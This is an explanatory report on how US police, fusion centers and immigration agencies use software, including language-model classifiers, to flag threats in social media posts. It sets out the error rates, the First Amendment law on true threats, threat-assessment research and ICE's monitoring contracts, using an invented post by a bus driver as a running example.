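# Automated threat assessment of online speech: accuracy, false positives and the cost to dissent

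## What is automated threat assessment of online speech?

Automated threat assessment of online speech is the use of software to search social media posts and other public writing for signs that someone may commit violence. In the United States the main users are police departments, federal agencies and fusion centers, which are state or regional offices where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. The software collects posts in bulk and flags a small share, and a human analyst decides which of those to pass on. Supporters point out that attackers sometimes announce their plans online and that no police force could read every post by hand. Critics answer that the searches also pick up jokes, song lyrics and lawful political anger, and that people who expect the police to read their posts may stop writing them.

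Much of the disagreement comes from the word "threat", which judges, intelligence agencies and psychologists who study attackers use to mean different things.

### The path of one post

Take an invented example. Dana, a bus driver in a midsize city, writes this on a public account:

> ICE took my neighbor this morning. Tuesday the council votes on renting these fascists the old jail. If it's a yes, heads are going to roll. Burn it all down.

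ICE is Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Dana means that she will speak at the meeting and campaign against any member who votes yes. A stranger who reads the post can't be sure of that.

The regional fusion center subscribes to a monitoring service. Before Tuesday's vote, an analyst entered the name of the city, "council", "ICE" and "jail", and the service copies every public post that matches, including Dana's. Software then scores each post. Some products look for listed words, while newer ones have a language model estimate how threatening the text is. "Heads are going to roll" and "burn" raise Dana's score above the level that triggers an alert, and her post appears on the analyst's screen with a colored mark beside it.

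People handle most of the process from here. The analyst opens Dana's profile, scrolls through a few months of posts and perhaps checks her name against police records. Closing the alert would take one click, but the council members are nervous, the meeting is four days away, and the analyst would be blamed if a closed alert turned out to be real, so the analyst writes it up.

The write-up can be a suspicious activity report, a record of behavior that an officer or analyst thinks may be linked to crime or terrorism. These reports go into shared databases, including the FBI's eGuardian system, where other fusion centers and the FBI's terrorism investigators can find them. Or the analyst may include Dana in a bulletin about the meeting and send it to every police department in the region. Many recipients will see only a one-line summary of her post. One police chief may ignore the bulletin,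 another may assign extra officers to the meeting, and a third may send two detectives to Dana's door to ask what she meant. If her answers alarm them, they can open an investigation.

Police leaders want more of this traffic. Mabin (2026), in *Written Statement of Joseph Mabin*, told a House committee that for Kansas City, then preparing to host World Cup matches, finding and communicating intelligence that officers could act on was a bigger challenge than connecting the agencies' systems. At the same hearing, Mike Sena, president of the National Fusion Center Association, described a successful case. Days before the 2026 Super Bowl, analysts at a fusion center in Sacramento found online content showing that a man meant to fly a drone into the closed airspace over the stadium. They passed the lead to the center covering the stadium, and police seized the drone. It helped that the man had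 a prior conviction for flying a drone over the same stadium in 2017 and dropping objects from it.

Sena also told the committee that tips come from local police, federal agencies, companies, venue security and the public, and that the country has no single reliable way to combine them and remove duplicates. Analysts type the same information into several systems. This probably means that if a detective clears Dana, the correction may never reach every copy of the report.

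Human reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real threat. *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) describes the case of Matti Saari, a 22-year-old student in Finland. In September 2008 police noticed videos he had posted of himself at a shooting range and interviewed him. He had a license for the gun and had broken no law, so they let him keep it. The next day he killed ten people at his school.

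### Who does the work

Fusion centers date from the years after September 11, 2001, when investigators concluded that agencies had each held information about the plot but had not combined it. Los Angeles County already had a model, a working group in which police, health and fire officials had shared terrorism warnings since the 1990s. Federal money spread the idea, and Mabin told the committee that homeland security grants, which began in 2003, had helped set up the Kansas City center and still sustain it.

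The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, counts 80 fusion centers. States and localities run them, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) contributes money, staff and access to federal intelligence. More than 3,200 people work across the network, according to Sena. NACCHO (2026), the national association of county and city health officials, describes DHS intelligence officers working inside the centers with local analysts, which is one way a city police tip becomes federal information. The Brennan Center also found that the centers soon expanded from counterterrorism to any crime or hazard. This expansion matters for Dana because an office responsible for every kind of public disorder has far more reason to read posts about a council vote than one charged only with stopping bombings.

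For most of the centers' existence, people have disagreed about whether they stop terrorism. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee reviewed 13 months of their reporting and found no case in which a center had uncovered a terrorist plot. Nearly 300 of the 386 unclassified reports had no connection to terrorism. DHS replied that the senators had refused to look at relevant data and had misunderstood the centers' purpose. In 2013 a House committee called the centers an asset, but it also complained that DHS had measured them by the number of reports they filed rather than the quality.

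Federal agencies also run searches. The FBI leads the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, squads of federal agents and local officers who investigate terrorism. DHS checks the accounts of travelers and visa applicants. The Brennan Center's *Social Media Monitoring*, last updated in March 2020, reported that the State Department was about to start collecting account names from roughly 15 million travelers a year and passing them to DHS for vetting. Contractors sell the collection and scoring software, and some sell finished alerts. Social media companies also run filters, mostly to decide what to take down, and they alert the police when they believe someone is in immediate danger.

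### The words for error

Anyone who wants to know how well such a system works needs a handful of terms.

- A threat flag is a mark that software or an analyst puts on a post or a person as a possible danger.
- A false positive is a flag on a post or person that poses no threat.
- A false negative is a real threat that nobody flagged.
- Precision is the share of flags that are real threats.
- Recall is the share of real threats that the system flags.
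- The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the system flags.
- The base rate is the share of all posts, or of all people, that are real threats.
- The threshold is the score above which the system raises a flag.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are real threats, while the false positive rate is the share of all harmless posts that the software flags. Analysts see almost none of those harmless posts.

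### Two ways for a flag to be false

Dana's post could bring a false positive in either of two ways, and they call for different remedies.

If the software flags her because it scores "heads are going to roll" as a plan to kill somebody, it has misclassified her post. Detecting threats of violence is a reasonable aim, but the system got the meaning of the post wrong. People make the same mistake without software. The Brennan Center recounts how border officers at Los Angeles airport turned away a British tourist in 2012 because he had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America" and dig up Marilyn Monroe. The first phrase was slang for partying, and the second was a joke from a television show.

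Now suppose instead that the analyst has asked the service for all posts that oppose the jail lease. The software correctly finds Dana's post, but the flag is still a false positive because she threatens nobody. The analyst's request caused the error by using an over-broad category, one that includes lawful speech. Better software would not help, since even a flawless detector of opposition to the lease would flag every peaceful opponent in the city, and a vendor who tested it would report perfect accuracy.

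Police in the United States run searches of this sort. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a law enforcement document for *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, which shows that police scan social media for posts against AI data centers. Koebler (2026), in *Cops Warned to Look for ‘Suspicious Behavior’ From People Opposing Flock*, reported on a bulletin about city council meetings on Flock, a company that sells license plate cameras to police. Officers were told to expect "emotional confrontations" and to look out for suspicious behavior among the company's opponents. Emotional confrontation is common at council meetings on any subject, and the opponents were there to speak to their elected representatives.

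The police reasonably reply that some opponents do turn violent. An agency that ignored this would be failing at its job. Terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage opens a 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, with two incidents from that April. A gunman fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center, and someone left a note there reading "No Data Centers". Four days later, prosecutors allege, a 20-year-old threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then walked to the company's offices and threatened to burn them down.

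The details of the Altman case, though, give little support to searching by opinion. Investigators say the suspect carried kerosene and a list of AI executives' names and home addresses, and had written online that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Many peaceful people hold that view, and a search for it would have returned him among all of them. The kerosene and the list of addresses set him apart. Veilleux-Lepage warns against treating skepticism about AI as a sign of extremism, and argues that a security crackdown on such opposition would probably speed up the turn to violence, because people resort to it more readily when they think the lawful routes are closed.

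An agency can also say that it collects posts about a meeting only to decide how many officers to send, and that nobody should read them as a list of threats. This is fair for a purely internal count, but less convincing once the agency shares names with outsiders in a document about suspicious behavior.

### What American law counts as a threat

The First Amendment protects most speech from punishment, including speech that is violent in tone, but not a "true threat", which is a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence. Three Supreme Court cases cover most of the law that applies to Dana's post.

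In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court threw out an 18-year-old's conviction for threatening the president. He had told a rally in Washington that he would refuse the draft, and that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Lyndon Johnson. The justices called this political hyperbole, noting that he had spoken at a political event, that the statement depended on a condition he had sworn would never come about, and that the crowd had laughed. Lawyers still cite *Watts* for the rule that context separates hyperbole from a true threat, and Midpage's case summary, *Counterman v. Colorado*, describes it the same way.

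*Brandenburg v. Ohio*, from the same year, concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of taking revenge on the government. It governs incitement, where a speaker urges others to break the law. The state may punish the speaker only if he intends to produce imminent lawless action and his words are likely to produce it. General advocacy of future violence is protected.

*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) deals with the speaker's state of mind. Colorado had convicted Billy Counterman of stalking the musician Coles Whalen through online messages. The trial court had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. Counterman argued that the state also had to show he knew they came across as threatening. The justices partly agreed. According to the U.S. Courts' syllabus, the state must prove that the speaker subjectively understood to some degree that the words were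 threatening, but recklessness is enough. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Counterman v. Colorado (2023)* explains recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial risk that others will take the messages as threats of violence.

Dana's post looks much like the speech in *Watts*. It is about a public vote, it is conditional, it names no one, and the phrase about heads is an old idiom for people losing their jobs. It also fails as incitement, because the vote is days away and nobody is ready to act. Two points count against her. The condition, unlike the one in *Watts*, could well be met on Tuesday, and a council member who has read about the shooting in Indianapolis might be genuinely afraid. If she had sent the same words to one member's private account ten times with a photograph of his house, a prosecutor would have a real argument. Dana's actual post is almost certainly protected.

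The legal test in *Counterman* depends on the speaker's state of mind, but software that scores text can measure only the words. The three cases also limit punishment, so police do not need proof of a true threat before they read a public post or visit someone's home. Separate rules cover what police may collect and keep.

### Making a threat and posing one

Threat assessment is also a profession, which the U.S. Secret Service developed to protect presidents. Its practitioners are mostly psychologists and investigators who work on one person at a time. They try to determine whether that person will attack, which is a separate question from whether a threat he made was illegal.

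The basic distinction in threat assessment, between making a threat and posing one, comes from *Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995). Many people who make threats don't pose one, because they are venting or want attention, and some people who pose a threat never make one. An investigator who waits for threatening words will therefore waste time on harmless people and miss some dangerous ones. Investigators should look instead for what Fein et al. call attack-related behaviors, such as getting hold of a weapon, practicing with it, or following a possible target.

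*Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000) covers all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. None of the 43 who attacked had sent the target a direct threat beforehand. Fewer than one in ten of the 83 had threatened the target or contacted the police with a threat. But two-thirds had said or written something, usually to family, friends or colleagues or in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack.

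Psychologists now call this habit leakage, which Meloy and O’Toole define as telling a third party of an intent to harm a target. They count a blog post, a tweet or a video as leakage just as they would a remark to a friend, and this is the best argument there is for searching social media. Leakage is one of eight warning behaviors that J. Reid Meloy and other researchers have proposed as signs that a person is moving toward violence:

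- pathway behavior, which is researching, planning or preparing an attack
- fixation, a growing preoccupation with a person or a cause
- identification with soldiers or earlier attackers, or with the role of agent for a cause
- novel aggression, a first act of violence that tests whether the person can do it
- an energy burst, meaning more frequent or more varied activity related to the target
- leakage
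- last resort behavior, which is rising desperation
- a direct threat to the target or the police

Meloy and O'Toole call the direct threat "arguably the least important" of the eight warning behaviors in cases of assassination and mass murder. They add that threats matter more when the person making the threat and the target have been close, as in a broken marriage.

Most of this research looks back at known attackers, and Meloy and O'Toole concede that the studies had no comparison groups. In the terms defined above, the two-thirds figure is a kind of recall. It doesn't measure precision, because nobody counted the people who said similar things and never attacked anyone. Meloy and O'Toole's account of Charles Whitman, who killed 14 people from a tower at the University of Texas in 1966, illustrates the problem. Five months earlier, Whitman had told a university psychiatrist that he thought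 about going up the tower with a deer rifle and shooting people. The psychiatrist did not report it, and later explained that he often heard such talk from students.

*Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) compared people who became violent after making a threat with people who did not. The researchers recruited 257 adults online, nearly all in the United States, who admitted to having made an explicit threat of violence between 2015 and 2020. They asked what else these people had done and whether violence had followed, and 133 said it had. Of those 133, 91 had researched, planned or prepared an attack, compared with 23 of the 124 who stayed nonviolent. Leakage was reported by 81 of the violent group and 17 of the nonviolent group. Direct threats to the target were common in both groups, at 83% and 73%. In a statistical model that included all eight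 behaviors, planning, energy bursts and novel aggression were each associated with roughly three to four times the odds of violence, and the other five did not improve the prediction.

The participants were paid volunteers recalling their own conduct, and the study counted both shoving and attempted murder as violence. Half the sample had been violent, a far higher share than in any stream of political posts. The study therefore cannot show how many of a fusion center's flags will be real. It does support the older finding that planning distinguishes dangerous people from angry ones far better than threatening language does. The nonviolent participants had shown two of the eight behaviors on average, so using the behaviors as a checklist would risk flagging nonviolent people.

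By this standard, Dana has said something that sounds like a threat but shows no sign of posing a threat. She has not bought a weapon, looked up anyone's address or told a friend she intends to hurt somebody. An assessor who interviewed her and two of her coworkers would close the case in an afternoon.

An analyst who has only a campaigner's account might see warning signs in it. She has posted about the lease every day for a month, and more often as the vote approaches, which resembles fixation and an energy burst. She considers herself part of a movement, which is close to one strand of identification. She goes to every council meeting, and Fein and colleagues list approaching possible targets at events as an attack-related behavior. Organized campaigners do all of this. The lists are meant for investigators who have interviews, records and a particular suspect, and outside that setting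 several of the items describe ordinary political commitment.

### Looser labels, and NSPM-7

Intelligence agencies classify people with labels that have no counterpart in court. A common one is "domestic violent extremist", which means a person in the United States who seeks political ends through unlawful violence. Because the definition requires violence, it should exclude nonviolent dissenters. But an analyst applies the label without a hearing, often before anything has happened, and has to infer the person's aims largely from their writing.

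On September 25, 2025, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), published in the Federal Register as *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025). It opens with a list of attacks: the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk earlier that month, the 2024 murder of a health insurance executive, two attempts on Trump's life and a shooting at an ICE facility in Dallas the day before the signing. Trump attributes this violence to organized campaigns under the banner of "anti-fascism" and lists the beliefs he sees as common to it. They include "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity", extremism on migration, race and gender, and hostility toward people with traditional views on family, religion and morality.

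Based on that diagnosis, Trump ordered the Joint Terrorism Task Forces to lead a national strategy and to investigate funders and organizations as well as people who commit violence. He told the attorney general to set priorities ranging from assault and threats of violence down to trespass and civil disorder, and to identify the "recurrent motivations, or other indicia" that such groups share, so that officers can find potential violence early. These indicators are easy to turn into search terms. Trump also told the attorney general and DHS to create grants for police who work on domestic terrorism, which gives fusion centers a financial reason to search for them.

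Other officials quickly took up the order. The law firm DLA Piper's client note *NSPM-7* (2025) quotes the treasury secretary on using the investigative tools of the Treasury and the tax agency, and the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum* records that Attorney General Pam Bondi sent instructions to all federal prosecutors and law enforcement agencies on December 4, 2025. Patel (2026), in *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent*, argues that the order has turned the cooperation built up after 2001 between federal, state and local police against the administration's political opponents. The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) makes a similar charge about charities and their donors. There is some evidence for Patel's claim about local police. Sledge (2026), in *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7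 Attacks on Antifa*, found local police accusing a legal assistance group of belonging to a vast antifa conspiracy. Senator Joseph McCarthy had targeted the same group in the 1950s.

Defenders of the memorandum can point out that Trump ties the beliefs to violent conduct, directs investigators toward federal crimes, and requires officials to act within existing law. The attacks he lists are real. But if Fein and Vossekuil are right, a list of beliefs is a poor way to find the next attacker. They found no profile that fitted American assassins, and few whose motives were purely political; most wanted fame, revenge or an end to their own misery. Their cases stop in 1996, and political motives may well be more common now. Even so, many millions of people hold at least one of the listed views, and hardly any of them will ever attack anybody.

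Dana's post fares worst under the memorandum. She calls immigration officers fascists, and the memorandum says the rallying cry of domestic terrorists is that law enforcement and border control are fascist. Her lines about heads and burning look violent. If she also joins a sit-in at the council chamber, she has committed trespass, which is on the list of priorities. A prosecutor would still have to contend with *Watts* and *Counterman*, because a presidential memorandum cannot change what the First Amendment protects. But the fusion center analyst, who decides only whether to keep the post and whom to send it to, now has an official reason to keep it and share it.

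## How do the tools turn posts into threat flags?

Software has to pick Dana's post out of everything else people wrote that day before an analyst can decide what to do with it. An agency usually needs several programs for this. One copies posts, others discard most of them and score the rest, and separate tools try to identify who wrote a post and whom that person knows. Each program works from the previous one's output, so an early mistake tends to carry through to the later steps.

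### Collecting and filtering

The tools can draw on any text a company can copy from the public internet. Babel X, a search tool that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has used to look into travelers, covers more than 52 social media platforms, millions of web addresses and parts of the dark web, according to DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* of the product. Zignal Labs, which began by helping political campaigns follow what people wrote about their candidates, claims in a pamphlet to analyze more than eight billion posts a day, according to Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025).

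Collection software copies the post along with the account name, the time and sometimes a place. The copy can leave out context that explained the post. If Dana had replied to herself an hour later with "at the ballot box, people", no analyst would see the reply unless the software copied replies too. Deleting the post might not help her either. ICE used a product called Giant Oak Search Technology (GOST) to check visa holders and to watch for threats to its own staff. DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* of GOST, approved in 2019, explains that the system stored some public pages because they were likely to drop out of search engines.

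A filter then reduces the number of posts. The simplest kind returns posts that contain words from a list, and the GOST form describes one in daily use. ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), which investigates the agency's own employees and also handles threats against them, listed words that might imply violence toward ICE and the names of leaders it thought were under threat. Each day GOST produced a report with screenshots of matching posts. OPR staff read the report and passed the threats they found credible to investigators.

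A word filter can't distinguish a threat from a quotation, a lyric or a joke. "I'd kill for some ice" contains a violent verb and, if the filter ignores capital letters, the name of the agency ICE. A reporter who quotes a threat will set off the same alert as the person who made it. Just Security's *Advances in AI Increase Risks of Government Social Media Monitoring*, published in late 2023, gives the example of people talking about a video game. Filters also miss threats written in slang. If the list has "kill" but not "unalive", the filter will miss "unalive" until an analyst updates the list.

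Analysts can also filter by place. In Babel X, a CBP user can draw a boundary on a map, called a geofence, and collect posts with location tags inside it. A geofence around a detention center would return posts by guards, visiting families and staff at a neighboring gas station. It would miss posts by anyone who keeps location tags off, as a careful attacker would.

Translation widens the search and adds its own errors. Babel X lets an officer type a word in English and search in more than 200 languages. According to the Just Security article, some Instagram users found the word "terrorist" in the English version of their profiles when the Arabic contained the word "Palestinian", the Palestinian flag and a common phrase meaning "praise be to God". An officer who reads only English would have no reason to doubt the translation. When CBP analysts save material from a Babel X search, the agency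 keeps it for 75 years, so a bad translation could remain on file after the person who wrote the original has died.

### Measuring mood

Sentiment analysis labels a text positive, neutral or negative. Marketers made it popular, and they can tolerate a fair number of mistakes when, for example, they want to know whether people like a new soft-drink flavor. In its crudest form, the software adds up words from a list, counting "love" as positive and "horrible" as negative. Some products also name emotions. 404 Media's *The A.I. Surveillance Tool DHS Uses to Detect ‘Sentiment and Emotion’* describes Fivecast ONYX, which charts a person's anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise over time. A chart in the company's sales material shows a target's anger and disgust peaking in early 2020, when many people were upset. CBP spent about $3.4 million on Fivecast software between 2019 and 2022.

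Three invented posts show how mood and danger come apart:

- "Great work, ICE. The kindergarten is safe at last." A word list would probably score this sarcastic criticism as positive.
- "Horrible news about the shooting at the ICE office. Those poor officers." This is sympathetic to ICE and would score as negative.
- "Can't wait to see his face on Thursday." This is cheerful, and could be about a birthday party or an ambush.

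Better software can detect some of the sarcasm, but it would still measure mood, and negative posts are too broad a category for an agency to monitor.

### From a score to a flag

A text classifier is a program that engineers train on several thousand posts, each of which people have labeled as a threat or as harmless. Training finds the settings that best reproduce those labels. If the labelers misread a dialect or a kind of joke, the classifier will repeat their mistakes.

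The simplest classifiers give each word or phrase a weight. Suppose one starts every post at −3.5, then adds 2.1 for "heads" near "roll", 1.4 for "burn", 0.9 for "fascists" and 0.3 for a named day. It subtracts 0.5 for "neighbor" and 0.2 for "council", because those words turned up mostly in harmless examples. Dana's total, z, is:

−3.5 + 2.1 + 1.4 + 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.5

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts any total z into a score between 0 and 1. Dana's score is 0.62. If she had written "people will lose their seats" instead of the phrase about heads, her total would have been −1.6 and her score 0.17, though her meaning would have been the same. Newer classifiers use neural networks, which take account of word order and can recognize idioms, but they still produce a score.

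The score becomes a flag only when somebody picks a threshold. Here are five invented posts with the scores a classifier might give them:

| Post | Score | Real threat? |
|---|---|---|
| "I know your street and I'm coming tonight with the rifle." | 0.94 | Yes |
| A verse from a murder ballad | 0.81 | No |
| Dana's post | 0.62 | No |
| A reporter's copy of Dana's post | 0.60 | No |
| "Finally found where he parks. Thursday, then." | 0.31 | Yes |

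With the threshold at 0.9, the system raises one flag, which is correct, and misses the man in the parking lot. Lowering it to 0.5 adds three false positives and no threats, so precision falls from 100% to 25% while recall stays at 50%. At 0.3, the system flags both threats and all three harmless posts. No threshold separates the threats from the harmless posts, because a quiet threat scores lower than a violent song. Precision would be much lower in a real stream, where harmless posts outnumber threats by far more than three to two.

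Choosing the threshold means deciding how many innocent people an agency will look at to avoid missing one attacker. That choice is often a software setting. According to the GOST form, ICE staff would "set threshold alerts" for certain visa holders, but the form does not include the level.

### Giving a language model a written rule

A large language model can flag threats without thousands of labeled examples. The agency defines a threat in ordinary English, and the software sends the model that definition with each post. The definition might read: "Flag a post if the writer seriously intends violence against a person or building. Do not flag figures of speech, lyrics, quotations or calls to vote." The model returns a label and, if the agency wants one, a sentence of explanation.

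This should help with some of the errors described above. The phrase "heads are going to roll" appears many thousands of times in a current model's training text, mostly in stories about firings, and the model processes the whole post rather than matching it against a list of words. It can also recognize a quotation that is in quotation marks. An analyst can check the model's explanation, though the model may produce a plausible reason for a wrong answer.

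The model still has only the text it is given. Nobody could tell from "Finally found where he parks" whether the writer is a stalker or a tow-truck driver. An agency can add the writer's earlier posts, which may show what the writer meant, but then it has to collect far more about everyone it checks. The threshold for flagging is now set by the wording of the model's instructions. "When in doubt, flag" and "flag only clear cases" will produce very different sets of flags from the same posts, and an official can switch between them without retraining the model or telling anyone.

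The same convenience makes over-broad searches easier. An analyst using a language model can search for criticism of ICE by typing one line, whereas a vendor building a classifier for it would have to find and label thousands of critical posts.

Running a large model on every public post would be expensive, so a sensible design runs cheap filters first and uses the model only on the posts that remain. But each stage can miss real threats. If a keyword list, a classifier and a language model each pass 90% of the real threats that reach them, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) reach the human reviewer, who never sees the other 27%.

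ICE already uses a language model on text that people send it. According to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in DHS's 2025 list of its AI systems, the model adds a short summary to each web tip and helps staff pick out the urgent ones. DHS classes this as "not high-impact". The system handles tips from the public rather than scanning social media, but a neighbor could paste Dana's post into the tip form. The analyst would then read the summary before the post, and a summary like "user threatens council over ICE lease" would reflect the post's wording but misrepresent Dana.

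### Finding out who wrote it

A flag on an anonymous account is of little use to a detective, so other tools try to identify the account's owner. They take a username, email address, photograph or phone number and return a possible identity. Some tools instead start with a known person and look for their accounts. ICE staff gave GOST between 30 and 50 facts about each visa holder they were checking, such as aliases, addresses and course of study, and GOST returned accounts that seemed to belong to that person. Staff then had to decide whether the accounts were the right ones.

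The typical error is to match a person to the account of someone else with the same name. A city may have several Dana Millers, and two of them may share an employer. ICE used Social Security numbers in GOST to tell people apart, but people don't post those on social media, so ICE can't use them to confirm who owns an account. Names from other languages are harder to match. Arabic names, for example, may include the names of a father and grandfather, and clerks spell the same name several ways in English. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Database for Finding ‘Derogatory’ Online Speech* reports that during a 2016 pilot, officials were still working with Giant Oak on how the system handled Arabic names. Julie Mao of Just Futures Law, a legal group that had also obtained GOST records, said the documents raised concern about discrimination against Arab communities.

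Face recognition can match the wrong person. The GOST form limited it to images already found for one subject, so the system compared a face with perhaps a few dozen others. In a search of the whole internet, a program that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million would return about a thousand wrong faces from a billion photographs. A mistake at this stage is especially bad for the person wrongly matched, because the threat may be real even though the police have come to the wrong house.

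### Mapping contacts

Once a tool has an account, it can list the people connected to it. SocialNet, sold by the American company ShadowDragon, does this. In *Statement of Work for ShadowDragon SocialNet through Maltego* (2023), a 2020 document that the privacy group EPIC obtained through a records request, ICE sought 100 licenses, each allowing at least 250 searches a day. An analyst enters a name or account, and the software searches more than 60 sites and draws a diagram of the person's links to others, which can hold thousands of records. ICE wanted it to uncover aliases and associates and to support inferences about a person's "lifestyle and physical location". 404 Media's *The 200+ Sites an ICE Surveillance Contractor is Monitoring* describes a leaked list showing that the number of sources had passed 200 by 2025.

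A link on such a diagram may mean friendship, an argument, a family tie or a journalist following a subject. A tool that draws every link as the same line discards the difference. Dana's diagram would include the council members she writes to and her sister. It might also include a man in another state who liked her post and has a record for arson, and an analyst in a hurry will notice him first.

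In 2018, DHS also contracted the University of Alabama at Birmingham to develop software that would decide whether an account linked to a "confirmed" pro-terrorist account should itself count as pro-terrorist. The contract, for a research project called Night Fury, was released in 2023. The researchers were to weigh the account's other connections and its content. This is more careful than treating every contact as guilty, but it still depends on judging the first account correctly. Contact mapping can also easily extend to political activity. ShadowDragon has advertised its tools for monitoring protests, and its chief executive said on a podcast that protesters shouldn't "be surprised when people are going to investigate you".

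### Scoring the person

As a last step, some tools rank people or accounts. GOST gave analysts a ranking from 0 to 100. A high number meant that the software rated the material relevant to the user's task, not necessarily dangerous, though a busy officer could easily confuse the two. Patrick Toomey, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, called the system "black box technology" in an email to 404 Media.

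Analysts could also give images a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and when they selected a search result as valuable, GOST used the choice to rank later searches. Search engines are normally improved this way, but in threat work the method can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose one analyst believes that anger at ICE is a lead and keeps selecting angry posts. The software ranks similar posts higher, the next analyst selects some of them, and they rise again. This feedback doesn't include whether any of the angry people ever hurt someone, so the ranking can get better at predicting what analysts select without getting better at predicting violence.

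The Night Fury contract also required the university to produce a "Risk Score" for accounts. Tech Newsday (2023) reports that DHS ended the project in 2019 before it met its goals.

### What ICE asked for

ICE's statement of objectives, its request for a company to watch the internet for threats, is the fullest public description of all these steps in one place. ICE explained the request by describing two years of rising threats, mostly starting on social media, that had spread to physical attacks on its offices and employees' homes. It wanted the company to look for threats against at least a dozen senior leaders, ICE staff and buildings in general, and particular employees on request.

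It then describes work that goes well beyond threats. The contractor must also watch for "disruptions" to ICE operations, a term that could cover a strike or a sit-in, and track whether posts are positive, neutral or negative by time of day, week and month. In the list of statistics required for the regular reports, the total number of negative references to ICE comes first, before threats against leaders, employees and buildings.

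ICE wants an analysis of whether people who make threats have a "proclivity for violence". Some of the evidence it lists is sensible, such as pictures of weapons, but it also lists "empathy" with a group that has violent tendencies. Psychologists who assess threats would want interviews and records before judging a person, as Fein and his colleagues recommended. ICE's only instruction on psychological assessment is "Provides psychological profiles", and it does not require a psychologist.

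ICE also wants the contractor to identify people by using face recognition to search the internet, recovering deleted messages and locating them more precisely than ordinary location tags allow. Within 24 hours of a request, the contractor should supply the person's name, birth date, Social Security number, addresses, employer, vehicle registration and criminal history, where available, and explain how it identified them. That explanation is a safeguard against confusing people who share a name. But if the full details can't be found, ICE will accept a partial name, a possible city and possible relatives, so an uncertain match can still lead to a file on someone.

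The contractor probably can't deliver some of this within the rules. ICE forbids it from entering restricted sites, impersonating real people or interacting with the people it watches, yet wants to know which websites a person visited before making a threat. Public posts don't reveal that, though perhaps a data broker could supply it. Parts of the document also look old. The required platforms include Vine, which closed in 2017, and StumbleUpon, which closed in 2018, even though the security section is dated October 2024. The Intercept found the request nearly identical to one from 2020 that led to a $5.5 million contract with the defense company Barbaricum.

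The contractor must send ICE a daily report by 11 a.m., even when there is nothing to report. On accuracy, ICE requires the contractor to write a quality control plan within 15 business days of winning the work. ICE also reserves the right to audit the contractor's tools, probably every month, quarter and year, and accepts reports only after its own experts agree that they are "complete and correct". The price is fixed, so the contractor earns nothing extra by raising more flags.

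A diligent official could do a lot with those powers, but would have no accuracy targets to audit against. ICE sets no minimum precision, no limit on false positives and no requirement to count past flags that turned out to be harmless, though it does ask for running totals of posts by platform. The contractor could choose to include accuracy figures in its quality control plan. DHS had demanded more in Night Fury, when it told the university to define and measure the performance of every method and tool, including the automated ones.

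### What agencies bought, and what runs by itself

ICE may not have bought everything it requested. In June 2025 it published a notice, *Threat Mitigation and Monitoring* (2025), inviting small businesses to describe in five pages how they would meet every requirement. The work statement had changed by then. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reports that the May 28, 2025 version named nine platforms, including Bluesky and Reddit, and kept the mood ratings and the daily reports of negative references. In September a Virginia firm, Amivero, won the order. Maxwell (2026), in *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users*, adds that the program lets contractors build profiles that can include locations and deleted messages, so ICE seems to have kept those requests too. It is unclear whether anyone writes psychological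 profiles.

The public record on the main products looks like this:

| Tool | What the agency wanted | What it bought | What software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOST | Checks on visa holders; daily keyword reports for OPR | Over $10 million in ICE payments from 2017, by 404 Media's count; a contract ended in August 2022 | Search, word matching, ranking, face matching |
| Babel X | Searches on travelers and other people of interest | Access for CBP, at first as a pilot | Search, translation, image recognition |
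| SocialNet | 100 licenses, with mood and network analysis | ICE is a customer, 404 Media reports | Search and diagrams of contacts |
| Zignal Labs | Real-time analysis for criminal investigations | Five-year ICE license, $5.7 million, through the reseller Carahsoft | Machine learning on posts, by the company's own account |
| ICE threat monitoring | Everything in the statement of objectives | Amivero order worth up to $8.19 million over three years | Unclear; ICE asked for automatic alerts and left the method to the contractor |

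The tools appear to automate less of the work than vendors' advertising suggests. Federal contract data list an average of 15 full-time staff on the Amivero order, according to YAC News, so people probably do much of the reading. DHS told its privacy office that a CBP user reviews every Babel X hit, and that CBP does not act on Babel X alone. Dataminr, another company whose software CBP uses, advertises more than 50 language models and similar systems. CBP told 404 Media for *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media* that it uses neither Dataminr nor ONYX to vet travelers or process their applications, but did not say what it does use them for.

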